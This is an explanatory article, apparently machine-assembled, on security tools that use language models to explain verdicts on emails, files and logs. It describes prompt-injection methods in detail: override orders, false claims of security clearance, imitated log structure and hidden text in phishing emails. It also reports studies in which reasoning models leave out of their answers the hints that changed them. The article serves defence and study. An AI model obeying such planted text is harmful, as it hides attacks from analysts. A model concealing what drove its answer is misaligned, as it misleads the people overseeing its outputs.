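# Explanations of security verdicts written by language models, and how attackers' content distorts them

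## How security tools write explanations, and where attackers' text enters

Security teams receive more alerts than they can read. Since about 2023, vendors have offered tools that hand part of the reading to a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to answer questions and write prose. For each email, program file or log entry, the tool returns a verdict (a label such as malicious, suspicious or benign) and an explanation, in which the model justifies the verdict or summarises the evidence for it. Most readers of these explanations work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems and investigates alerts. They rely on the explanations during triage, when they first sort alerts and decide which need further attention.

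Much of what the model reads comes from the person under suspicion. A phisher writes the email, an intruder chooses the web address recorded in a server's log, and a malware writer chooses the text strings inside the program. This text can change the model's verdict, and it can change the explanation even when the verdict stays right.

### One email through a tool

In an invented case, a clerk who pays invoices for a furniture importer receives an email that appears to come from a timber supplier. The sender asks her to follow a link and confirm new bank details before Friday's payment. The link's visible text shows the supplier's web address, but the link leads to a domain registered nine days earlier. In a short paragraph near the end, the sender writes that the supplier is changing mail providers and that messages may come from an unfamiliar address for a few weeks. The clerk finds this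 odd and reports the email to the security team.

Ordinary software, with no language model involved, first extracts the message's headers (sender, reply address, subject, and the results of the authentication checks that the importer's own mail server ran on arrival), then the body, then the links with their true destinations. The tool may also add its own findings. Microsoft says its Phishing Triage Agent analyses the email's text, opens files and links in a safe environment, reviews screenshots, uses threat-intelligence feeds and searches the organisation's other security data.

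These pieces of evidence differ in provenance, the record of who or what produced them. The phisher wrote the subject, the body and the visible text of the link, but not the domain's registration date or the authentication result. However, anyone who owns a domain can set it up so that its mail legitimately passes the authentication check.

Next the tool assembles a prompt, the full text that the model will read. The prompt begins with instructions that give the model's task, the permitted verdicts and the answer format. The extracted fields follow. The model returns "malicious" with an explanation that cites the new domain and the pressure to change bank details. An analyst reads the explanation, perhaps opens the headers to check, blocks the domain and warns the finance department.

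According to Microsoft, its agent closes alerts that it classifies as false alarms and leaves those it classifies as real threats open for a person to investigate. Both come with an explanation, but few people have a reason to read the explanations of benign verdicts, because those incidents are already closed. Analysts can overturn a classification, and for email alerts they can save the correction as a lesson that the agent applies to similar messages later. An analyst misled by a wrong explanation could therefore pass the error on to future cases.

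### Three ways of producing an explanation

The order in which a tool generates its verdict and its explanation matters, because text that comes second cannot have caused what came first.

In a reasoning-first design, the model writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict. The clearest released example comes from content moderation, the screening of posts and messages against a platform's rules. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two freely downloadable models that take a written policy and a piece of content. The model generates a chain of thought (step-by-step reasoning in prose) and then a decision, and the developer can read both. OpenAI uses the same approach internally in a tool named Safety Reasoner, which among other things checks the output of its image and video generators. In some recent launches, safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total computing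 power. Other developers have made reasoning optional to reduce the computing power it uses. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a moderation model with three settings: no reasoning, reasoning for every policy, or reasoning only where the model predicts that the case is hard. In the third setting, if the model misclassifies a hard case as easy, it gives a verdict without an explanation.

In a verdict-first design, the model commits to a label and then justifies it. Developers can also set up gpt-oss-safeguard to answer this way. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* advises them to ask for a decision followed by a brief justification, and its sample output has the label at the top and one sentence of justification at the bottom. The model still works through the policy in a separate reasoning channel before it answers. A single answer can therefore contain two explanations, the long reasoning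 before the label and the short justification after it. A moderator who sees only the justification is reading text that cannot have produced the label, because the model wrote it afterward.

*OmniGuard* (2025) describes a moderation model for several kinds of media. It lists the model's output as a safety judgement, the categories of violation and a written critique, in that order, and calls the critique an intermediate representation of the decision process. If the model generates its output in that order, this description overstates the critique's role, because the model has already given its judgement before it writes the critique.

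In a two-model design, one system reaches the verdict and a language model writes the explanation. The closest released example is a research dataset from *AutoMalDesc* (Apostu, Preda and colleagues, 2025), a project of the security company CrowdStrike and the University of Bucharest. The researchers collected 900 scripts, small programs of a kind that attackers often use, and labelled them using pattern-matching rules, runs in a sandbox (an isolated machine in which a suspect program can do no harm) and expert review. A general-purpose language model then wrote the descriptions with the help of the sandbox reports. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) recommends a similar division of labour for moderation, in which a small classifier returns only labels and a written explanation is added when somebody asks for an audit trail. A language model used this way can describe the evidence,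 but it has no access to what decided the verdict inside the classifier.

The published descriptions of two deployed security tools do not specify the order. One tool is Code Insight, a feature of VirusTotal, Google's service for scanning submitted files with more than 70 antivirus engines. *Reversing at Scale* (Quintero, Bennett and Tarter, 2025) explains how Code Insight handles programs for Apple devices. A compiled program is often too large for a model to read whole, so software first extracts the points where execution starts, the imported and exported functions, relevant strings, and summaries of selected functions. Google's Gemini model then writes a short summary in a single call. In a one-day trial on 9,981 new files, Code Insight labelled 164 malicious, while the antivirus engines together flagged 67. Manual review confirmed several pieces of malware that no engine had caught and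 30 false alarms by Microsoft's engine that Code Insight had avoided. The developers ran the trial themselves and give no error rate for the 164 files.

The other is Microsoft's SOC assistant, now named the Security Alert Triage Agent because Microsoft has extended it beyond phishing to some cloud and identity alerts. It supplies an explanation and a diagram of its workflow with every verdict. A post on Microsoft's community site lists the steps as analysis, classification, the addition of threat intelligence, and then a verdict with an explanation. This list does not establish whether the model writes its reasons before or after it chooses the label.

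Even when a model demonstrably writes its reasoning before its verdict, the reasoning may not determine the verdict. Na trained small moderation models on the same 127,465 examples with and without written reasoning. One model with 1.24 billion parameters scored 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without, on a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. When Na had a reasoning model write its reasoning afresh several times, the majority verdict changed on 5.08% of inputs. A similar test in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) changed 2.5% of verdicts on text. Na concludes that the reasoning mostly justifies a verdict the model has already reached.

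The rewriting test is weak on its own, because a model that produces much the same argument every time will reach the same verdict every time, even if the argument decides the verdict. Na's second measurement partly answers this objection. Na fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal state at the moment of the verdict, then applied it to the state near the start of the reasoning. The classifier's confidence that the input was harmful was about 0.67 at both points. However, these results come from small models on short labelling tasks. OpenAI, whose models are far larger, says that asking for a justification makes the reasoning more careful, but its guide gives no measurements to support this.

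### Faithful, correct and plausible

People who call an explanation good may mean that it is faithful, correct or plausible. A faithful explanation names what produced the verdict. A correct explanation makes true claims about the item, whether or not those facts produced the verdict. A plausible explanation convinces a reader, whether or not it is faithful or correct. Testing faithfulness requires an experiment on the tool, such as removing the cited feature to see whether the verdict changes. To check correctness, someone has to examine the item, and to check plausibility, someone has to find out how readers react.

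The invented email can show each property without the other two. Suppose that the tool returns "malicious", which is right.

The explanation might say that a date is in the future when it is actually today's, because the model treats any date after its training data ended as forged. If the analyst substitutes last year's date, the verdict changes to benign, so the explanation faithfully reports what drove the verdict. The reason it gives is still false, and it will not convince anyone who checks the date.

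Suppose instead that the link's new domain produced the verdict, while the explanation cites the email's length of 140 words and its arrival on a Tuesday. Both details are correct, but neither affected the verdict, and nobody would block a sender because of them.

The explanation might instead report a failed authentication check and an attachment containing a hidden program, even though the domain again caused the verdict. Many phishing emails have both, but this one passed the check and has no attachment. A busy analyst may well accept the explanation, and because the verdict is right, blocking the sender won't reveal the mistake.

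Published examples show similar gaps. Quintero and colleagues report that Code Insight accurately described how one component of a legitimate programming tool communicates, but labelled it malicious because the same behaviour in another setting would suggest a hidden control channel. An accurate description is therefore not evidence enough that the verdict is right. Apostu and colleagues report the opposite error. Before they trained their model for the task, it described a malicious script as a clean copy of a well-known web library and labelled it benign. The description is fluent and specific, so a reader with no time to open the script has little reason to doubt it. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) warns that the chains of thought of gpt-oss-safeguard, which the reader sees in full, can also contain invented content, including language that does not reflect the developer's policy.

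### Instructions and evidence in one stream

A language model receives the tool's instructions, the names of the fields and the phisher's paragraphs as one sequence of text. Conventional software can keep commands and data apart. A database, for example, can receive a query separately from the values to search for, so that it never runs those values as commands. Language models have no equivalent separation. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that the model has to tell evidence from instructions when both arrive as plain text.

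Developers mark the boundary between the policy and the content being judged. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the policy goes into a "system" message and the content into a "user" message. OpenAI trained the models to follow the system message where the two conflict, which makes that behaviour likely but cannot guarantee it. In one of OpenAI's tests, the system message forbade the model to output a phrase unless a secret condition held, and a user message was written to get the model to output it. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 0.728 out of 1 and the smaller 0.512, both below the general-purpose models from which OpenAI derived them (0.780 and 0.639). These scores show that a labelled boundary can fail, but they do not measure how often a hostile post would change a moderation verdict, because OpenAI ran the test in a chat setting, which is not the intended use.

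Prompt injection exploits this weakness. It is text placed in the material a model reads in order to change what the model does or concludes. The familiar form is a command. For instance, the example email might contain a line, invisible to the clerk, that tells the software to mark the message as safe.

A false account is attacker-written text that makes suspicious evidence look innocent without instructing the model. One example is the paragraph about the supplier's new mail provider, which gives a reason for the strangest feature of the email and contains no command for a filter to catch. The phisher may have written it only for the clerk, but it works on the model in the same way. In *ALIBI*, a study of false accounts inside program files, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) note that a model can obey its own instructions throughout, produce orderly reasoning and still reach the wrong conclusion,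 because the attack has changed what the evidence appears to mean.

Any tool that reads outside text faces some of this risk. An assistant that summarises web pages mostly reads pages whose authors are not trying to deceive it, and an attacker first has to get text onto a page that the user will retrieve. Security tools, by contrast, examine material because its author may be hostile. Pandey and Bhujang observe that the attacker's text also reaches these tools without extra effort, because an internet-facing server routinely records each request, including the web address, the name the visiting program reports and any username the sender tried. The attacker needs no password or access to the internal network.

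Attackers can also put text in a program file's strings and descriptive details. Choi and colleagues point out that models treat such text as evidence even if the program never executes the part of the file that contains it. A tool cannot simply discard the attacker's text, because some of it can help reveal the attack. In the invented email, the phisher's demand to act before Friday is one of the best signs of fraud.

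### What can go wrong in the output

An attacker can gain from an explanation without turning "malicious" into "benign". Pandey and Bhujang count three outcomes as useful to an intruder: a benign label on a malicious event, a summary that omits or plays down the attack, and a recommendation to take no action. Choi and colleagues add partial successes. Many teams work through their queues in order of severity, so a downgrade from malicious to suspicious can delay the investigation, and a correct verdict with lower confidence is a weaker alert for the analyst who receives it. With the invented email, the possible distortions would look like this:

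| Distortion | What the analyst might receive |
|---|---|
| Changed verdict | The label is "benign", with reasons to match. |
| Omission | The summary covers a supplier's question about an invoice and leaves out the link. |
| Innocent reinterpretation | The explanation mentions the unfamiliar domain and puts it down to the change of mail provider. |
| Lowered confidence | The verdict is still "malicious", but the stated confidence is 55% where it would have been 95%. |
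| Abandoned analysis | The tool returns a refusal or an error and gives no verdict. |
| False advice planted in the output | The explanation recommends confirming the bank details by telephone and supplies the phisher's number. |

Several of these can occur together. If the explanation reinterprets the domain as innocent, the label may also change to benign, or the confidence may only drop. Some would be easier for a team to notice than others. A supervisor who monitored only the verdicts could spot a missing label, and might spot a wrong one by comparing it with another tool's. The missing link and the phisher's telephone number would affect only the prose, so someone would have to compare the explanation with the email to catch them.

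## Phishing emails: does the explanation reflect the reasons for the verdict?

In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability*, Kuikel, Piplai and Aggarwal (2025) used phishing emails to run the kind of experiment needed to test faithfulness. They hid words in each email to estimate how much each word contributed to the verdict, did the same for the explanation, and compared the two sets of contributions.

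### How hiding words measures their contribution

For example, a model might assign the three-word email "confirm bank details" a 0.30 probability of phishing when all three words are hidden and 0.80 when all three are visible. Together the words add 0.50, which the researcher has to divide among them.

Hiding one word and noting the drop is not enough, because a word's effect depends on its neighbours. "Confirm" may count for little alone and for a great deal next to "bank". The researcher therefore tries each word in many combinations. If the probability is 0.40 with only "bank" visible and 0.75 with "confirm" and "bank" visible, then "confirm" has added 0.35 in that combination. The average over all combinations is the word's Shapley value, a quantity that game theorists devised to share out a team's winnings among its players. An email of p words has 2^p combinations, far too many to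 try, so in practice researchers draw a random sample. For a word j and N sampled combinations s that leave j out, the estimate is:

φ(j) = (1/N) × the sum over all s of [P(s with j) − P(s)]

Here P(s) is the probability the model gives to its verdict when every word outside s is hidden. Language models process tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Kuikel and colleagues replaced each hidden token with a filler token.

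Suppose the three contributions are 0.35, 0.10 and 0.05. Dividing each by the sum of their absolute values, 0.50, gives shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A word that lowered the probability would have a negative share.

The explanation takes more work to analyze because it is many words long. For each word the model writes, the researcher estimates how much each word of the email raised the probability of that choice, then averages these estimates over the whole explanation. In the example, the shares might be 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, which would mean that "details" influenced the explanation most.

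CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity of the two lists. Kuikel and colleagues adapted the measure from *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023). Multiplying the shares word by word and adding the products gives 0.07 + 0.04 + 0.07 = 0.18. The geometric length of each list is the square root of 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01, so the product of the two lengths is 0.54. The score is 0.18 / 0.54, or about 0.33. Identical lists score 1, and lists that point in exactly opposite directions score −1. The score in the example is low because "confirm", which contributed most to the verdict, had little influence on the explanation.

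Kuikel and colleagues applied the measure to 20 phishing emails from a long-running public collection and 20 legitimate ones from the archive of the energy company Enron. They tested Meta's Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as well as WizardLM-2-7B, a similarly sized model with extra training in following instructions.

| Model | CC-SHAP, phishing | Right verdicts, phishing | CC-SHAP, legitimate | Right verdicts, legitimate |
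|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.966 | 40% | 0.978 | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.955 | 30% | 0.974 | 100% |
| WizardLM-2-7B | 0.123 | 80% | 0.192 | 95% |

WizardLM-2-7B caught 16 of the 20 phishing emails but had the least agreement between its verdicts and explanations. The two Llama models caught 8 and 6, and their verdicts and explanations agreed almost perfectly.

### What agreement between verdict and explanation is worth

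The Llama models labelled every legitimate email correctly, but they also labelled most of the phishing emails as legitimate. A model biased this way can base its verdict and its explanation on the same words every time and still miss the attack.

One email in the experiment posed as a security survey from Chase Bank. Llama-2-7B labelled it legitimate, with a CC-SHAP score of 0.991. It cited the subject line, the sender's name, which matched the bank named in the subject, and the link, which it said led to a secure site. The attacker controlled the subject line, name and link, and the model could not check whether the site was secure. WizardLM-2-7B labelled the same email phishing, with a score of 0.285, and pointed out that the sender's address did not belong to the bank's domain, the fact an analyst would most want. Llama-3-8B also labelled it phishing and scored 0.900, so the only model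 with the wrong verdict had the highest score of the three.

An attacker could produce the same result on purpose. If the paragraph about a new mail provider in the invented email leads a model to return "benign", and the model then bases its explanation on that paragraph, CC-SHAP will be close to 1, an excellent score, even though the paragraph's claim is false.

Kuikel and colleagues present the score as a test of the model's internal faithfulness and consistency. Parcalabescu and Frank, who invented it, say that it measures only self-consistency. They accept that a faithful explanation should depend on the same parts of the input as the answer does, but say that an unfaithful one could too. A model might process the same words one way to choose a label and another way to justify it, and comparing inputs would not reveal the difference. Researchers also cannot calibrate the score against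 known cases, because nobody knows the true reasoning behind a large model's answer.

Parcalabescu and Frank report the same problem with other tests of faithfulness. They ran several on 11 models, and the results depended heavily on the choice of test. When Llama-2-7B judged whether one sentence follows from another, the share of its explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65% across tests.

CC-SHAP also differs from faithfulness as an analyst would understand it, because it measures which words influenced the explanation, not which words the explanation mentions. A model can score 0.97 without naming the feature that decided the verdict. An explanation can also score low even if one sentence names the real reason, because the score averages over all of the text. The explanation from WizardLM-2-7B, for example, contained headings and general remarks about how phishers operate, which could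 have lowered its score.

The Llama scores are puzzlingly high. Llama-2-7B scored 0.966 in the phishing experiment, but between −0.16 and 0.09 in the results that Parcalabescu and Frank tabulate for three reasoning tasks. The highest score in those results was 0.35, from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on a task where it was right 49% of the time and guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Emails may produce more agreement than logic questions, or the difference may come from the prompts or from the way Kuikel and colleagues hid words. They do not compare their scores with the earlier ones, so the cause is unknown. Parcalabescu and Frank also found that models with conversational training tended to score higher than the raw versions, whereas in the phishing experiment the two raw Llama models scored far above the instruction-trained one.

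Forty emails are too few to compare detection rates precisely. By a standard calculation, 16 right out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from 56% to 94%, and 8 out of 20 with a rate from 19% to 64%. WizardLM-2-7B was probably the better detector of phishing in this setup. The gap between scores of 0.97 and 0.12 is much too wide to be chance, but three models are too few to establish the general trade-off between consistency and accuracy that Kuikel and colleagues suggest. The models in this comparison appear to have had no special training on phishing. In another part of the study, the order reversed after training on up to 5,000 emails. The Llama models were then right on 90.9% and 93.3% of validation emails, and WizardLM-2-7B on 83.7%.

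All three models date from 2023 and 2024 and are small by current standards, so their results don't show how often today's systems misjudge an email. The experiment does show that an explanation drawing on the same evidence as the verdict is not enough reason to trust the verdict. One model's explanations did this almost perfectly, yet it missed 12 of 20 phishing emails.

### Two systems that add an explanation afterwards

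Other researchers use a separate component to write the explanation, and it can draw on the detector's findings. *MultiPhishGuard* (Xue, Spero and colleagues, 2025) divides an email among three instances of GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. One reads the body, another the links, and another the headers and authentication results. Each returns a label and a confidence, then its reasons. A further component, trained by trial and error on labelled emails, gives each instance a weight suited to the email. The weighted sum of the three phishing probabilities determines the final verdict. Another instance of GPT-4o then merges the three sets of reasons into one paragraph of plain language.

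The published instructions for this last step mention the three sets of reasons but not the weights. Suppose the link reader gives a phishing probability of 0.9 and has a weight of 0.6, while the other two give 0.2 and 0.3 with weights of 0.2 each. The total is 0.54 + 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.64, and the system returns "phishing" almost entirely because of the link. Even if every sentence were correct, a summary that gave the three readers equal space would misrepresent how the system reached its verdict.

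The system detected phishing well. It classified 97.89% of 979 phishing and 3,000 legitimate emails correctly. It raised false alarms on 2.73% of the legitimate emails, compared with 20.47% for a single instance of GPT-4o.

Xue and colleagues judged the explanations mostly by automatic measures of style. Adding the plain-language step improved fluency, topic consistency and the Flesch reading-ease score, which rose from 27 to 41. They call this moderately easy to read, although Flesch scores from 30 to 50 conventionally count as difficult. They also compared the system's text with an analysis that one cybersecurity expert wrote of some of the phishing emails. On a scale from 0 to 1, the plain-language step raised the overlap in individual words from 0.42 to 0.59, and an automatic measure of similarity in meaning from 0.64 to 0.82.

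Neither comparison shows that the claims are true. The sentences "the link leads to the bank's site" and "the link does not lead to the bank's site" share nearly all their words, and an analyst needs to know which one is right. The expert saw only phishing emails, so that comparison does not cover explanations of benign messages. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets contain no reference explanations and that they ran no user study.

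The paper did not test whether the explanations reflected the reasons for the verdicts, although it had most of the material to do so. It included a rerun of the system without the link reader, and on 19 of 402 phishing emails in one collection the full system was right where the reduced one was wrong. The evidence from the links apparently made the difference in those 19 cases, so a faithful explanation would have to mention it. One person could have checked all 19 explanations for this in an afternoon.

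Dalmiere, Auriol and colleagues (2025), in *In-context learning for the classification of manipulation techniques in phishing emails*, came closer to testing whether such claims are correct. They used GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, to judge whether each of 40 manipulation techniques was present in 100 French phishing emails, and an expert reviewed the answers. Accuracy, weighted by how common each technique was, came to 0.76. The model was less accurate on the kinds of claims that fill phishing explanations. It reported time pressure in 29 emails, and the expert agreed in 13. It reported an appeal to authority in 27, and the expert agreed in 5. It also missed the threats in 17 of the 29 emails that contained them. The expert worked alone and started from the model's answers, which may have made the results look better than an independent check would. All 100 emails were phishing,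 so a tool could have given the right verdict on every one while citing pressure tactics that were not there.

*A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (Sajad U P, 2025) tries to tie the explanation more closely to the detector. The detector is DistilBERT, a compact model that outputs only a label and a confidence score. For each email, a method called LIME hides random words 1,000 times, records how the detector's output changes, and fits a simple formula that weights each word for or against phishing. A small language model, Flan-T5-Small, then receives the label, the confidence score and the ten words with the largest weights, and writes an explanation of one or two sentences. Because this explanation is based on measurements of the detector's behaviour, it should be more faithful to the detector than one that a model composes freely.

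The published examples show how this advantage can be lost when the weights are turned into prose. In an email that threatened legal action unless the recipient confirmed an identity, "your" had by far the largest weight, at 0.275, followed by "account" at 0.101. "Your" also heads the list for both of the sample phishing emails that the detector caught. A faithful explanation would say that the detector reacted above all to the word "your", which most readers would find a poor reason to distrust a message. The sentences that Flan-T5-Small wrote mention none of the ten words and refer instead to urgency, clickbait or financial risk. Sajad U P had instructed the model to relate the words to common signs of phishing such as these, so the more convincing reasons may come as much from the instruction as from the detector.

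A missed attack among the samples is more worrying. The email mentions a small problem with a subscription renewal and asks the recipient to review an attached document. The detector labelled it legitimate with a confidence of 0.71, and the explanation read, "The message appears routine and contains no social-engineering cues or suspicious tokens." Two harmless emails in the same set received the same explanation. Yet the list for the missed email included two words, "your" and "subscription", that had counted towards phishing, so the explanation conflicted with the evidence the model was supposed to base it on. Sajad U P argues that explanations help people to seek a second check when confidence is low or when the text mentions borderline signs. This explanation mentioned none, so only the confidence of 0.71 could have prompted a reader to check.

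Sajad U P evaluated the explanations in a pilot with 30 volunteers, recruited on social media, who submitted emails of their own choice. On a five-point scale, they rated the explanations 4.34 for clarifying the result and 4.22 for being concise and keeping to essentials. These ratings concern plausibility. The pilot had no group that saw verdicts without explanations, and it did not measure whether anyone noticed a wrong verdict. Experiments on users' responses to phishing advice address that last question more directly.

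The system also resists a narrower range of attacks than the word "robust" suggests. With 20% of the characters in each email corrupted, the detector was still right 93.2% of the time, while a version without the special training fell to 54.5%. But misspelling is only one way to evade a filter. The missed subscription email had no misspellings and got through because its tone was calm.

### Manipulated emails, scored by verdict alone

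In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (December 2025), Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues deliberately altered phishing emails and tested three larger commercial models. On 2,000 unaltered emails, half of them phishing, GPT-4o was right 95% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 94% and xAI's Grok-3 88%.

For one set of attacks, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite phishing emails in polished business language while keeping their requests. For another, they added six kinds of prompt injection: a direct instruction to change the task, a claim that the email belonged to a genuine transaction, an order from a supposed supervisor, an assertion of certainty, a statement that earlier warning signs were false alarms, and a note that security systems had verified the source. All six also included the label the attacker wanted. The table gives the share of phishing emails that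 each model labelled safe.

| Manipulation | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in business language (189 emails) | 4.2% | 12.7% | 0% |
| Direct instruction alone | 4.2% | 1.3% | 12.3% |
| All six kinds of injection (1,134 cases) | 1.1% | 2.9% | 1.6% |

The 10–40% success rate given in the study's conclusion does not match these results. Even the 12.3% for Grok-3 may be too high. According to the description of the data, the researchers added the direct instruction to 1,000 phishing emails without first removing those the models already missed, and Grok-3 had been wrong on 12% of the unaltered set.

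The last row shows that Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o missed fewer of the rewritten emails when an injection was added, a result that Hasan and colleagues do not discuss. They made the 1,134 cases by adding each of the six injections to each of the 189 rewritten emails. Claude Sonnet 4 missed 12.7% of the rewritten emails without an injection and 2.9% with one, and GPT-4o's miss rate fell from 4.2% to 1.1%. If the emails were otherwise the same, as the description implies, the injections helped these models detect the phishing more often than they hid it. That makes sense, because genuine senders have no reason to tell a filter how to classify their emails. Polite rewriting gives a model no such clue, and it was the more successful attack against Claude Sonnet 4, although it had no effect on Grok-3.

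Translation mainly caused false alarms. When the researchers translated 170 legitimate emails into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi, the average share that Claude Sonnet 4 labelled phishing rose from 2.4% to 24.1%. For GPT-4o it rose from 10.0% to 13.7%, and for Grok-3 from 24.1% to 43.3%. Only nine phishing emails per language remained in this test, too few to show whether translation helps an attacker.

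Hasan and colleagues did not ask for explanations, so they could not score them. Their main prompt forbade any text beyond the label, and the version that called for step-by-step analysis told the model not to output it. An email that was still labelled "phishing" therefore counted as a failed attack. The results cannot show whether a model that labelled a rewritten email as phishing would have described the sender as a verified supplier or left out the request for bank details. Kuikel and colleagues scored explanations but did not manipulate the emails. Combining the two designs would require little more than saving the explanation of each email before and after it is manipulated. This matters in practice because phishing emails with hidden text for AI tools have already turned up in real mailboxes.

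### Do reasoning models disclose what changed their answers?

Researchers outside security have tested disclosure with exam questions. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models from nine developers. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without help and then with a hint that pointed to a wrong option. There were six kinds of hint. Three claimed that a Stanford professor favoured the option, that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, or that an automatic grader expected it. Two others placed the option in the question's metadata or presented it as stolen from the answer key. The sixth only moved the option to first position.

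When a model switched to the hinted option, Young counted the hint as the cause and checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged it. Another language model, acting as judge, found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of the 10,276 such cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and model size did not predict them.

Models acknowledged hints that looked like cheating most often and social pressure least often. They acknowledged the stolen answer in 79.4% of cases, the grader in 77.7%, the metadata in 69.9%, the professor in 53.9% and their own supposed earlier answer in 35.5%. A phisher who writes as the bank or the finance director uses a form of the professor hint, and a forged note that a scanner has cleared the message resembles the metadata hint.

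These percentages depend on what counts as disclosure. The judge counted a hint as disclosed only if the chain of thought presented it as something the answer depended on. A more lenient procedure, which first searched for telltale words and accepted any mention, gave 82.6% overall and 97.3% for the professor. So the models nearly always mentioned the professor, but in about half the cases they did not present the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. Young had no human labels to decide between the two methods.

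Young cites an earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues with even lower figures, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged influential hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. In Young's own test, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged them 74.8% of the time. He attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The gap between the two experiments is a reason not to quote any of these numbers as the rate at which models are honest about their reasoning.

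Young also used a simple keyword search to compare the chain of thought with the final answer that a user sees. Across the 12 models, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the general-purpose model from which OpenAI derived the larger gpt-oss-safeguard, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets this gap as suppression. It may also be a result of the prompt, which asked the models to select exactly one answer, because a reply that consists of a letter and a sentence has little room to describe influences. Either way, if a security tool passes on only a short justification, the analyst may never see the influence that the longer reasoning mentioned.

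The method carries over to security tasks better than the numbers do. An exam hint has no bearing on the right answer, whereas a sender's statement about a new mail provider might be true and relevant. Security tools also tell their models to be suspicious of the material, which Young's prompts did not do, and this could make models either more resistant to such statements or more likely to mention them. A test would run the tool on the invented email with and without the phisher's paragraph. If the verdict is "benign" with the paragraph and "malicious" without it, a faithful explanation has to name the paragraph as the reason. A passing remark that the supplier is changing mail providers would not be enough, because the analyst would take it for background and not learn that the verdict depended on the sender's claim.

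## Network logs: summaries that leave out the attack

A phisher has to get past any filter and then persuade the person who opens the email, but text that an intruder writes into a server's log is seldom read by a person. A busy website can add thousands of log entries an hour, and the analyst reads a summary written by the language model behind a SOC assistant. That model may be the only thing that processes the full text of a particular entry.

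### From a web request to the prompt

Suppose the furniture importer also runs an online shop. In an attack called SQL injection, an intruder types a database command into the shop's search box, hoping that the shop will run it and return customer records. The server logs the request whether or not the command works. It fills in the time, the network address the request came from and the response code, but the intruder supplies the search text and the user agent, a line that normally contains the visiting program's name and version. The server records that line unchanged, so the intruder can replace the name and version with a sentence.

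Other software copies the entry to a central store of logs from the whole company. The next morning an analyst asks the assistant what happened overnight. The assistant searches the store for relevant entries and places them in the prompt along with its instructions, and the model writes a summary. The intruder never contacts the assistant, and a single request delivers both the attack and the text meant to hide it.

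A firewall can block a request and still record the attacker's text in its log. In August 2026 SC Media reported a demonstration by the company Tenet in which Cloudflare's web firewall blocked a request and logged the event, including the user agent. An AI agent later read the entry when somebody asked it to review errors. Cloud storage logs have the same weakness. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that whoever writes or requests a stored object chooses its name, which then appears word for word in the log.

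### The same text, three tasks

Pandey and Bhujang measured how such text affects a model's output. In May 2026 they tested GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model that was already old. They generated log entries from templates, using field names and attack types from two public research datasets. The attacks included SQL injection, mass testing of stolen passwords, and scanning for weak points. The model read each entry and gave a verdict, wrote a summary or recommended a response.

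To every malicious entry they added one of four kinds of text, in a randomly chosen field that an attacker could control:

- a direct order to disregard earlier instructions
- a false claim of authority, as if a senior member of the security team had already cleared the entry
- an imitation of the log's structure, which made the entry appear to end and an official verdict to follow
- an order that looked like encoded data

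Combining the four kinds of text with the three tasks and four levels of defence gave 48 conditions, each with 120 malicious and 80 benign entries. The table shows how often the text succeeded on malicious entries when the tool had no defences.

| Inserted text | Benign verdict | Distorted summary | Unsafe recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct order | 0% | 7% | 9% |
| False authority | 68% | 49% | 34% |
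| Imitated structure | 17% | 96% | 39% |
| Order resembling encoded data | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A summary counted as distorted if it accepted the inserted instruction, omitted the attack or concluded, contrary to the log entry, that the activity was benign. A recommendation was unsafe if it advised no action or discouraged escalation.

Direct orders never changed a verdict, with or without defences. A false claim of authority changed the verdict on 82 of 120 malicious entries to benign. Imitating the log's structure changed only about 20 verdicts but distorted about 115 of 120 summaries. Pandey and Bhujang attribute this contrast to the freedom a summary allows. A verdict answers one question, while writing a summary also involves choosing which evidence is important, what to leave out and how to express doubt, and the inserted text can influence each of these choices.

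The table only partly supports the paper's claim that summarisation is the most vulnerable task. False authority did more damage to verdicts than to summaries. On average, without defences, the attackers' text distorted 38% of summaries and changed 21% of verdicts, and most of that gap comes from the imitated structure. Under the scoring rules, a summary could also fail in three ways and a verdict in only one, which would raise the rate for summaries even if the model were equally easy to mislead on both tasks.

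Pandey and Bhujang also report no results for malicious entries without inserted text, so some of the failures might have happened anyway. The zeros in the last row suggest that few would have, since those entries contained the same types of attack and the model missed none of them. However, a strange instruction can itself arouse suspicion, as it apparently did in the email experiment by Hasan and colleagues, so the model might miss more ordinary malicious entries than that row implies.

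### What a count of benign verdicts misses

A SOC that feared manipulation could count how often its assistant calls something benign and investigate any sudden rise. This might reveal 82 changed verdicts, but it would be of little use for summaries. Pandey and Bhujang report that, for the imitated structure without defences, 96% of summaries were distorted but 0% contained an explicit benign label.

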